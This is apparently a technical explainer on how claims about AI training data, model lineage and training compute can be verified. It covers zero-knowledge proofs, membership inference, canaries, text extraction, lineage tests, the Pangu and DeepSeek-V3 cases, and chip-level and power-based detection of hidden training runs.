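LoRA trains only a small number of parameters. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and changes only A and B, two thin matrices whose thickness is called the rank. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, A and B together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W, so the proof covers changes to about 0.4 per cent as many numbers as W contains. Akgül and colleagues don't state how many parameters they trained or which base model they used.

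Nobody can put the speed in context without knowing the base model. Their paper implies that each proof covers a batch of 64 examples. At the lower rank, each proof took 16.8 seconds on a server with up to four GPUs, which is more than 100 times as fast per GPU and example as Liao and colleagues' best result. The base model may have been much smaller, or the proof system much better. The step counts are also inconsistent, because one pass over the 200,000 training examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, but the reported proofs for a single pass cover 10,000.

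Another weakness is that the equations don't have to hold exactly. To save computation, the system approximates softmax and accepts updates within a small tolerance. Akgül and colleagues argue that developers can't exploit this to cheat because the limit applies to every step. They don't show how far a developer could steer the model by pushing updates to the limit in the same direction over thousands of steps. Forgers defeated Proof-of-Learning by exploiting its tolerance, so this possibility needs testing.

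Akgül and colleagues say they publish the proofs, manifests and build files for each run, which should make an independent check possible. No independent reproduction seems to have appeared yet, so the timings are best treated as provisional.

### What a perfect proof leaves open

Suppose proofs took little compute to generate and the developer of the invented model published a flawless proof for all 500,000 steps. The proof would rule out the first of the four ways the signed attestation could be false, which is that the developer never trained on corpus-v3. It would also rule out undeclared training between the proven start and the final weights, but several other problems would remain.

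The proof wouldn't establish where the data came from. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general problem with a weather report. Cryptography can ensure that a program fetched the report from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. Similarly, a proof can bind a licence label to a document without showing that the author granted the licence.

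The developer could also change the data before committing to it. For example, it could add millions of answers from a competitor's model to corpus-v3, and the proof would still be valid as long as it trained only on that corpus. An outsider could also plant poisoned documents before the commitment, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list this among ZkAudit's main limitations.

If training starts from an existing model, the proof does not show how that model was made. ZkAudit allows a public model as the starting point, and Akgül and colleagues' system requires a public set of starting weights. A developer could train a model on disputed data, publish it as a base model, and then validly prove that they fine-tuned it on harmless data. As with Proof-of-Learning, the verifier would need a separate proof for each earlier model.

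### Which premise the proof removes

With a signature, the insurer reasons as follows:

1. The developer asserts P.
2. The developer asserts P only if P is true.
3. Therefore, P is true.

The signature establishes only the first line, and the insurer has to take the second on trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, the insurer can replace both premises:

1. This proof of P passes the check.
2. Nobody can feasibly produce a passing proof of P if P is false.
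3. Therefore, P is true.

The new second premise concerns mathematics and software, so the developer's character no longer matters. Liang and colleagues put the security of their system at about 127 bits, which means a forger would need roughly 2¹²⁷ operations. If the researchers designed and programmed the system correctly, the chance of seeing a valid proof of a false statement is practically zero. Some versions of ZkAudit also depend on secret values that more than 75 participants helped generate, at least one of whom must have been honest.

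This applies only when P is the statement about D, s and W. If the claim is that a document is "general" or "licensed", the insurer still needs the original premise about the developer's knowledge and honesty.

The proof also doesn't identify who made it. An insurer that wants to hold someone responsible for the labels still needs a signature. The developer could provide both the proof and the signature by including the proof in the predicate of a signed attestation.

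## What can be checked from the finished model alone?

A developer has to cooperate before anyone can replay its training, inspect its records or check a zero-knowledge proof. An author who suspects a developer of training on her novel usually gets no such help and has only the finished model. Her options depend on what access she has to it. If the weights are public, she can compare them with those of other models. If an online service returns token probabilities, she can measure how well the model predicts any text she chooses. Many services return only the model's answers, which rules out several of the tests below.

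### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given example was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried it on classification models from Google's and Amazon's commercial services, using data that included hospital discharge records. They trained a second model to distinguish the first model's predictions on its training examples from those on other examples.

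For a language model, the usual starting point is its loss on the text. A low loss on the novel may mean that the developer trained on it, but it may also mean that the prose is easy to predict. The strongest attacks separate these explanations with reference models, which the tester trains in the same way as the suspect model, some with the text and some without it. They then calculate a ratio for the text x:

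Λ(x) = p(loss | trained with x) / p(loss | trained without x)

Here p is how often the reference models in each group have a loss like the suspect model's. If Λ is large, the loss is more typical of models trained on x, and the attack classifies x as part of the training data.

This works poorly on large models because developers typically train them only once over most of their data. In the invented run, a novel of 130,000 tokens would fill about 3 per cent of one batch out of 500,000, and later batches would gradually reduce its effect on the weights. The model may also predict the novel well because it resembles other novels in the corpus. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to the size of the training data and the overlap between texts inside and outside it.

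In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested the method with far more computation than an outsider is likely to have. They trained over 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and settled on 128 reference models for each attack. Their main measure is the AUC, the probability that a random training example gets a higher score than a random example from outside the training data. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

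For models trained once on an amount of data suited to their size, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest one. Training repeatedly on the same data made the attack stronger. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

Even the most confident guesses were often wrong. Of the 1,000 examples with the highest scores, 713 were training examples, whereas a random selection would have contained about 500. A score that high therefore multiplies the odds that an example was in the training data by about 2.5, only slightly more than the factor of 2 for a signature in the insurer's earlier calculation.

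Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what cheaper attacks can achieve, though the bound is experimental and a new kind of attack might exceed it. But the author couldn't afford their attack. At $117,000 per training run, 128 reference models like the invented one would cost about $15 million, and she would also need the developer's recipe. Some earlier papers reported an AUC of about 0.8 with much cheaper methods. However, they compared texts from before and after the model's cutoff date, when the developer stopped collecting data, so an attack could succeed by distinguishing old texts from new ones.

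Fine-tuning data is easier to detect, since developers often train on a small dataset several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, focusing on tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. Both models usually give high probability to easy tokens, so those tokens are weak evidence of membership. The attack needs token probabilities from both models but no training. It doesn't work in the same way for the first 2 trillion tokens of the invented model, because that model began from random weights and has no earlier trained version to compare it with.

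### Why a positive result doesn't prove much

The author may want to convince a judge, who will ask how often the test accuses developers wrongly. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can answer this for a large commercial model. (This is a different team from the one that forged Proof-of-Learning logs.) The false-positive rate is

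FPR = Pr(test flags x | developer trained without x)

This probability is calculated over all the models the developer might have produced without the novel. To estimate it, the author would have to train such models herself, but she doesn't know what else was in the dataset or how the developer trained on it. Even if she did, training them would be too expensive. Researchers have tried three ways around this problem, and Zhang and colleagues criticize all three.

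One way to estimate the test's false alarm rate is to run it on texts published after the model's cutoff date and count how many it flags. Newer texts mention newer events, so the model's loss on them may differ for reasons unrelated to whether it was trained on them. The count can mislead even without such differences. Suppose a model trained without the novel has a 50 per cent chance of an unusually low loss on it, but always has a high loss on the newer texts. The author would count no false alarms, although her test would wrongly implicate half of the developers who hadn't trained on the novel.

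Another way is to use only texts from just before and just after the cutoff, which are more alike. This doesn't help with older works. A developer may also have collected a source long before the official cutoff, in which case none of the texts were in the training data.

Dataset inference uses versions that the author held back, such as unpublished drafts, and checks whether the model predicts the published version better. But a model may do so without having trained on the text, because authors usually improve their final versions and publication affects what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data, its model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because reviews,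 encyclopedia articles and fan pages use the name.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag examples that weren't in the training data but closely resemble examples that were. An accused developer can demonstrate this to a court to discredit the auditor. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) also takes the side of a model owner who wants to rebut a membership inference claim, and forged training logs could play a part in such a dispute.

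The argument is convincing for models with secret training data, but membership inference still has uses. Hayes and colleagues could measure error rates because they had trained all the models themselves. Even when its error rates are unknown, an attack that takes little compute can help an author decide which texts or models to examine more closely.

### Planting a random string

An author can create the missing comparison herself if she acts before publication. Suppose she generates 1,000 random strings of the same length, picks one at random, and hides it as a "canary" in the web page with her novel. When the hypothetical model is released, she measures its loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest.

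If the developer didn't use her page, the model has no connection with the draw. Some string will still rank first, perhaps because its digits happen to form a common date, but each of the 1,000 strings had the same chance of being the one she published. The published string therefore ranks first with a probability of 1 in 1,000. More generally, if the author accepts any of the first k places among N equally likely strings, then

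FPR ≤ k / N

Ranking in the top ten would give a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues prove this bound without any assumptions about the model's design or the rest of its data, so the author doesn't have to train any models.

The probability that the developer is innocent also depends on how likely that seemed before the test, so it isn't simply 1 in 1,000. If the author initially thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the developer had used her page, and the model would certainly rank the string first in that case, first place raises that chance to about 91 per cent. Repeated tests also weaken the evidence, because the chance of at least one false first place rises to about 2 per cent if she tests 20 unrelated models.

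The author must be able to show that she didn't pick the string afterwards. She could register a digest of the list and the chosen string in a transparency log before publishing the page. The string should also be meaningless, so nobody quotes or discusses it. If another website copies the whole page, a model trained on the copy may rank the string first even though its developer never visited her site.

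*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, plants a token in its files and searches the tested models' answers for it. The token has 28 characters, each from a set of 16, and should appear by chance about 2 × 10⁻²² times on average in a trillion characters of random text. A search of 528 harmless strings also produced no false alarms. But a hit could mean that someone had pasted the benchmark's files into the prompt, so *AgentFairBench* treats it as a warning and not as proof that a developer trained on the test.

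The main weakness of canaries is that they may leave no trace in the model. A model is unlikely to learn a random string well if it sees it only once, but a developer can easily find and delete a string that appears hundreds of times. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) tested whether a developer could filter out canaries in DNA data. The canaries were shorter than real sequences but otherwise indistinguishable from them on the measured features. Canaries may be easier to filter out of text, because a random string in a novel doesn't look like prose, whereas random DNA looks much like real DNA.

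*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) therefore uses canaries that human readers and automated scanners are meant to miss. It reports an AUC above 0.86 even after someone has paraphrased the whole text, because some canaries steer the topic and their meaning survives. This would be very useful against a developer that rewrites its data. However, a canary with a meaning is more likely than a meaningless string to influence other writers, and the 1-in-1,000 calculation is valid only if that doesn't happen.

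Zhang and colleagues also recommend watermarks. To add one, a language model writes or rewrites the text, using a secret key to favour certain words. A model trained on enough of this text will favour the same words. They cite research in which detection worked when 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. For the invented model, that would be 100 billion tokens, or about 770,000 novels. A watermark therefore suits a company that suspects a competitor of training on its model's answers. But even the 20 billion tokens of such answers in the earlier example would be only 1 per cent of the corpus, which is below the share in the cited research.

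### Extracting the text

For a novel already in print, the most convincing evidence is for the model to reproduce it. If a model continues a short prompt with a long, unusual passage word for word, coincidence is hardly a possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues express this as

FPR ≲ (number of prompts tried) / (number of plausible continuations)

Suppose a passage has 50 tokens and only two tokens are plausible at each point. There are then about 10¹⁵ possible continuations, so the chance of an accidental match in 1,000 prompts is about one in a trillion. This estimate assumes that all continuations are equally likely, which isn't true of real prose, and nobody can count the plausible ones exactly. It still shows why a tester should use short prompts and look for long passages, and why a plot summary is weak evidence, since the model could have learned the plot from reviews.

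*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes extracting text from four commercial models by giving each one the beginning of a book, asking it to continue, and then repeatedly asking for more. In the most successful experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, reproduced 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word. However, most experiments on the eleven books still under copyright recovered no more than 10 per cent of the text. The method requires only the model's answers, which is the least access needed by any test here.

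If the weights are public, a tester can also calculate how likely the model is to produce each passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) does this by moving a window through a book and calculating a probability at each position.

Extraction shows that the text reached the training data, but not how it got there. The developer may have bought the book, downloaded a pirated copy or collected pages that quote it. Failure to extract a text is much less informative. Hayes and colleagues couldn't extract any of the 713 training examples that their attack had correctly identified. They calculated that even the easiest would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

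### Testing whether one model comes from another

A developer who claims to have started training from random weights may have started from someone else's model instead. Training changes all the weights, but it usually leaves many traces of the starting point.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) looks for these traces in the order of a model's hidden units, the small processing elements that number in the thousands in each layer. Their order doesn't affect the model's answers. It comes from the random starting weights, so there is no reason to expect unit 17 in one model to resemble unit 17 in an unrelated model. Fine-tuning changes the units but leaves them in place. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other and checks whether paired units are in the same position. It then combines the results from all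 layers into a p-value, the probability of at least this much agreement if the two models were independent.

The researchers tested 21 models that share the architecture of Llama, Meta's family of public models. For all 69 pairs of related models, their main tests gave p-values too small for the computer to represent. To check for false alarms, they trained two models on the same dataset with different random starts. The p-values lay between 0.12 and 0.82, as they should for independent models. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B.

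A dishonest developer could defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues designed another version that pairs the units twice, using two different parts of the same layer. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree. This version works across different architectures, but its p-values are approximate. It still detected a derived model after the researchers retrained any one of the model's 32 processing layers from scratch.

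Without the weights, a tester has to compare the models' outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random prompts to a suspect model and its supposed parent, and count how often the two produce the same next token. They also count how often the suspect agrees with each of several unrelated control models. If it agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with any control, they conclude that it derives from that parent.

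This approach assumes that related models behave more alike than unrelated ones, which isn't always true. In one comparison by Zhu and colleagues, CodeLlama differed more from its base model, Llama 2, than two independently trained models differed from each other. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data can cause false positives and that heavy fine-tuning can hide a real connection. They also mostly tested models whose developers weren't trying to avoid detection.

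*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses optimised rather than random prompts to make the base model consistently prefer one token over another, then checks whether the suspect model has the same preferences. It reports almost no false positives, but the test could be weaker on a service that limits queries. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) still describes it as challenging to infer a model's ancestry reliably from queries alone.

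### Traces of the data order

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, take advantage of the same fading memory as the earlier test of training transcripts. A palimpsest is a parchment on which earlier writing remains faintly visible beneath later writing. Similarly, a finished model tends to predict late training examples slightly better than early ones. The owner of a base model knows the order of its training data and can calculate

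ρ = rank correlation between log p(xᵢ) and tᵢ

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the suspect model gives to example i and tᵢ is the example's position in the owner's run. If the owner shuffled the data at random and the suspect has no connection with that run, any correlation is due to chance. This makes the p-value valid whatever the data contains. The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over many examples.

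The table compares the four tests. Precision is the share of reported relationships that are real, and recall is the share of real relationships that the test finds.

| Test | Access to the suspect model | Models tested | Result | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | 21 models, 210 pairs | p of 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less for related pairs | Still worked after 750 billion more tokens |
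| Nikolić and colleagues | Next tokens | Over 600 models, 30 million to 4 billion parameters | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall | Heavy fine-tuning can hide the relationship |
| *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* | Token-level responses or repeated answers | 5 base models, about 700 suspects | High detection rate, almost no false positives | Survived fine-tuning and compression |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Token probabilities or estimates of them | 41 fine-tuned models, 1 to 12 billion parameters | p of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases | p below 10⁻⁴ after 2.3 trillion more tokens |

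Of the six exceptions in the last row, three were models whose fine-tuning had made them much worse at predicting ordinary text. To get the result after 2.3 trillion more tokens, the testers had to run 256 million tokens through the model, which could be expensive on a commercial service. Kuditipudi and colleagues can also test a piece of text without access to the model that wrote it, but they need either several hundred thousand tokens or copies of the base model with the last part of its training repeated in a new order.

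Their test also contradicted a public training record. The documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, one of the open Pythia models, lists its training data as a version of the Pile dataset without duplicate documents. But the model's predictions followed the order of the original version, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. A signed attestation based on that documentation would have named the wrong dataset, even if everyone involved was honest. The test could detect the error only because the order of the data is public. A private developer could allow a similar check by disclosing the order of part of its data, and Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest the Wikipedia articles.

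### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. It is a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. On 4 July, an anonymous critic using the name HonestAGI published a paper on GitHub alleging, based on a comparison of weights, that Huawei had derived the model from Qwen 2.5 14B, a smaller model from Alibaba, and hidden this.

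The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), compares the statistical distribution of the weights in the models' attention layers, which relate the words in a text to each other. It reports an average correlation of 0.927 between the two models, far above the level it gives as typical. It concludes that Huawei "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that Huawei built the larger model out of the smaller one and continued training. Another clue, reported by zhangxinyue (2025) for the news site TMTPost, is that Huawei's published code contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

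Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. The lab said that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that Huawei had trained it entirely on its own Ascend chips (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). It acknowledged using other open-source code, which would explain the copyright notice. The notice is evidence of where the software came from, not the weights.

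The correlation of 0.927 is harder to interpret because it isn't a p-value. To turn it into one, a tester would need to know how often independent models of similar design reach the same figure. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which the raw distance between weights was larger for some related models than for unrelated ones, and they had to calibrate such distances before using them as evidence. A comparison of distributions also ignores which unit has which weights, so similar training methods could conceivably produce similar distributions without any copying.

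The paper's argument that its fingerprint survives long training is partly circular. The paper says the match between Pangu and Qwen after a claimed 15 trillion tokens of training demonstrates robustness. But the match demonstrates this only if Pangu started from Qwen, which is what the fingerprint is supposed to establish.

None of this shows that Huawei's account is true. "Trained from scratch" is only an assertion, like "random" in the invented attestation, and Huawei's choice of chips doesn't determine the starting weights. According to The Decoder, the analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remains. zhangxinyue reports that its author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The accusation and the denial did not settle where the weights came from. Both companies have published their models, so the unit-pairing test for different architectures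 could provide better evidence, as could Huawei's early checkpoints.

### What a negative result means

A test that rarely gives false alarms can still miss most of what it looks for. Let α be the false-positive rate and β the probability that the test detects a text the developer did use. Then:

- A hit multiplies the odds that the developer used the text by β / α.
- A miss multiplies them by (1 − β) / (1 − α).

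Suppose the canary has α = 0.001 and the model would rank it first in 20 per cent of the cases where the developer used the page. A hit then multiplies the odds of use by 200. If the author initially thought use and non-use equally likely, a hit raises the probability of use from 50 to 99.5 per cent, while a miss lowers it only to about 44 per cent. The developer therefore can't cite a miss as meaningful support for "not trained on this novel".

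Lineage tests have a higher detection rate, so a negative result is stronger evidence. If a test detects 85 per cent of derived models and has very few false alarms, a negative result lowers the probability that a model came from the candidate parent from 50 per cent to about 13 per cent. This calculation covers only one candidate parent and assumes the developer isn't trying to evade the test. "Training began from random weights" is a completeness claim, because it rules out every existing model as a parent, including private ones that no outsider can compare. One match with Qwen would refute it, but negative results for a hundred public models would leave the private ones untested.

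A developer can also borrow from another model without copying its weights, by training a new model from random weights on a competitor's answers. Zhu and colleagues' tests will correctly classify the two models as independent. If the developer claims to have started from random weights and used "nothing else", the tests won't reveal that the second part is false.

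## Can a claim about training compute be checked?

A buyer who downloads the invented model can count its 7 billion parameters, but can't tell from them how long the developer trained it. According to the attestation, training took 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Anyone who wants to check this figure can start by estimating it with either of two common calculations.

### Estimating compute from the model and from the chips

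One estimate uses the size of the model and the amount of data. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to change the weights takes about twice as much, or another 4 FLOP. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter and token:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²²

This estimate leaves out attention, the calculations that relate tokens to each other. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives a fuller formula, under which attention would add about 15 per cent if the model had 32 layers, represented each token with 4,096 numbers and read 4,096 tokens at a time. The estimate also counts only the arithmetic that the method requires. Many training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them, so the chips may execute up to a third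 more operations.

The other estimate uses the hardware:

compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that training achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips wait for memory, data and each other. The calculation for the invented developer's 19-day run used an assumed rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each accelerator. If the accelerators were NVIDIA H100s, whose 16-bit peak is 9.894 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, their utilisation was about 40 per cent.

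An outsider usually has to guess the utilisation. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) often assumes 30 per cent when no better figure is available. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an average of 18 per cent on newer B300 chips. Someone who knows only the number of chips and the running time could therefore misestimate the training compute by a factor of more than two.

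If the developer publishes the figures for both estimates, an outsider can set the two estimates equal and solve for the utilisation. If the utilisation is 150 per cent or 2 per cent, at least one of the published figures is probably wrong. *DES-LOC* (2025) uses the same equation to predict training times.

### A consistency check on DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough figures to check a claim about its training compute. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and only those count towards the compute. Pre-training, the main stage, covered 14.8 trillion tokens and used 2.664 million hours of NVIDIA H800 chip time.

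6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

3.3 × 10²⁴ / (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip

According to a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the H800 differs from the H100 in its 64-bit arithmetic and its links to other chips, so the H100's 16-bit peak should apply to it as well. The utilisation is then about 35 per cent, slightly below the range for Llama 3.1. The paper gives 250 billion FLOP per token instead of the 222 billion from the rule of thumb, which raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the utilisation to 39 per cent. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is about twice as high, so neither percentage is suspiciously high.

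DeepSeek's reported running time of less than two months also fits, since 2.664 million chip-hours take 54 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubted DeepSeek's figures. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours to train, about 11 times DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours. But Llama uses all its parameters for every token, and by Zhao and colleagues' count it needs about 10 times as much computation per token as DeepSeek-V3. If the two companies trained on similar amounts of text, this difference explains most of the gap.

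The check would have exposed a careless falsehood, but a developer who knows the formula can easily invent figures that pass. If DeepSeek had claimed 400,000 hours for the same model and data, each chip would have had to work at 2.3 times its 16-bit peak, which is too fast even for 8-bit numbers. But if DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and hours as it reported, the calculated utilisation would still be 35 per cent.

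Some of the agreement may also come from DeepSeek's own arithmetic. The company gives a rate of 180,000 hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly 2.664 million hours. It may have calculated the total from the rate instead of adding up logs, so the two figures don't confirm each other.

DeepSeek's best-known figure, an estimated cost of $5.576 million, is the 2.788 million GPU hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The company states that this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data, so developing the model cost more.

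### At least, at most, and for which model

A developer that gives a compute figure may be claiming that it used at least that much compute, that it used at most that much, or that this compute produced a particular model. Each claim needs different evidence.

A developer can provide evidence that it used at least a stated amount of compute. A bill for 58,000 accelerator-hours shows that it paid for enough computing time to train the hypothetical model, though it could have used the time for something else. An auditor can get better evidence by repeating random segments of the training transcript, because each genuine segment took a known amount of computation.

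A claim that training used at most a certain amount of compute matters when rules apply only above a threshold, because developers then have a reason to understate their figures. This is a completeness claim, since it means that no other chip, whether owned, rented or borrowed, did further training for the model. To check it, a verifier has to know about all the developer's hardware and what it was doing.

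A list of the developer's chips can provide a rough upper limit. At full speed, 1,000 H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. If a regulator is sure that the developer has no other chips, it knows the developer didn't exceed this total. That may be enough to show that a small developer stayed below a high threshold. But the limit is about 370 times the invented model's figure, so to confirm "at most 8.4 × 10²²" the regulator would have to account for nearly all the remaining chip time.

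To check a claim that particular compute produced a particular model, a verifier needs evidence linking the chips' work to the model's weights. Remote attestation by secure hardware can provide this link, but bills and electricity meters can't. Choi and colleagues note that training transcripts could also be used to verify the amount of compute, as well as the data.

### Who holds the outside evidence?

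Several kinds of evidence come from parties other than the developer.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental bills | Cloud providers | Accelerator-hours bought | Other accounts and providers, and the developer's own chips |
| Chip inventories | Chip makers and resellers | The most compute an owner could have used | Resold, rented or untracked chips |
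| Electricity readings | The utility, or an inspector with a meter | Energy used at a site | Which jobs used it |
| Network traffic | The data centre, or an inspector with a tap | Whether many chips worked on one job | Which model they trained |
| Counters and logs on the chips | The chips' owner | How busy the chips were, and with what kind of work | The owner may falsify them |

Cloud providers are in the best position to keep records, since they already measure usage for billing. But a developer could split a training run between several providers so that none sees a large one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that one actor may be coordinating many apparently separate customers. Providers would have to combine their records to detect a split run, and each would also have to recognise which of its customers' jobs were training.

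Electricity bills can help check compute claims only for very large runs. If each of the 128 accelerators drew 1 kilowatt, including cooling, the 19-day run would use about 58 megawatt-hours. A 100-megawatt data centre uses that much in 35 minutes, so the run would be too small to notice in its monthly bill.

### Shavit's proposal

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how governments could combine several of these sources to detect large training runs that break agreed rules, even if another government is hiding them.

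The system starts on the chip, where built-in software briefly pauses the chip's work at random times, copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory, and hashes the copy. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the inspectors trust. Because the times are random, the owner can't swap in harmless weights just before the software copies them.

For every hash, the owner must later produce a training transcript that leads to the recorded weights. This connects the chip's work to a particular model. If the transcript is genuine, the inspectors can calculate the compute from it and check whether the training followed other rules, such as limits on the data.

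Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build a hidden stock. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, compare their serial numbers with the register, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit considers these visits necessary because physical tampering can defeat a chip's electronic protections but usually leaves visible damage.

The number of visits depends on the size of run that the inspectors want to catch. Shavit's table assumes a 90 per cent chance of detection within 30 days of a run's end and one snapshot per chip every ten days. With these values, his formula comes to roughly

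inspections per year ≈ 884 × C × a / H

where C is the number of chips, a is the FLOP that one chip can perform in a day, and H is the threshold. For an owner of 100,000 H100s and a threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, inspectors would need some 2,300 visits a year. For a threshold of 8.4 × 10²², they would need about 91,000, or nearly one for every chip. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, because snapshots from before a run crosses the threshold don't incriminate anyone.

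The proposal therefore suits rules about the largest runs. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

Shavit presents the system as a design with open problems. It depends on transcript checks that forgers can't defeat, and the checks Choi and colleagues later developed can still miss small changes. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use by 2023, many without the necessary security features. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit found no simple way to tell these programs from training. Some chips would have to be exempt from logging, and a developer could train on those.

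*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a simpler kind of logging called compute accounting. A meter in the chip records clock cycles or a similar measure of activity, and the chip signs the readings with its own key. This would help establish the total compute used without revealing weights, but a count of clock cycles doesn't show whether the chip was used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

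### Telling training from other work

In 2026, several researchers tested whether physical measurements can identify training. A chip's power draw varies differently over time during training than during ordinary use of a model, because in training the chip also calculates corrections and updates the weights.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine counters built into NVIDIA GPUs, including power, temperature and memory use, to detect training. Their software mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training. At that rate, a cloud provider that ran 10,000 non-training jobs would wrongly flag about 300. The provider could reduce these errors with a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more training.

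The counters suit a provider monitoring its customers, because the provider controls the machines. A developer that owns its chips could falsify the readings, so Rahman and Tajdari assume secure hardware would protect the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around a GPU's power cables. The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise. An inspector would own the probe, but would need access to the building and probably a permanent presence there.

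Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used software that learned what the operator's declared work looked like and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of model training. It detected all 188 training episodes hidden within declared work, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Inspectors would have to make sure that nothing else runs while they make the reference recording of the declared work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the software can later miss training without giving any sign that it has failed.

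One meter for a whole data centre would be far more convenient. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the repeating power pattern of training. The chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. The table compares the findings.

| Work | Measurement | Tested on | Main result | Against disguised training |
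|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in counters, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one GPU | 930 recordings of 5 seconds | 97% accuracy | Weaker against one of four disguises until the researchers added a rule |
| Kimpson | Current probe on one GPU | 23.4 hours, one small model | Flagged at least 99.9% of 5-second training windows | The same for the five disguises tested |
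| Kimpson and colleagues | One power meter for the site | Simulated data | Detected at least 96% of runs, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% over a day |

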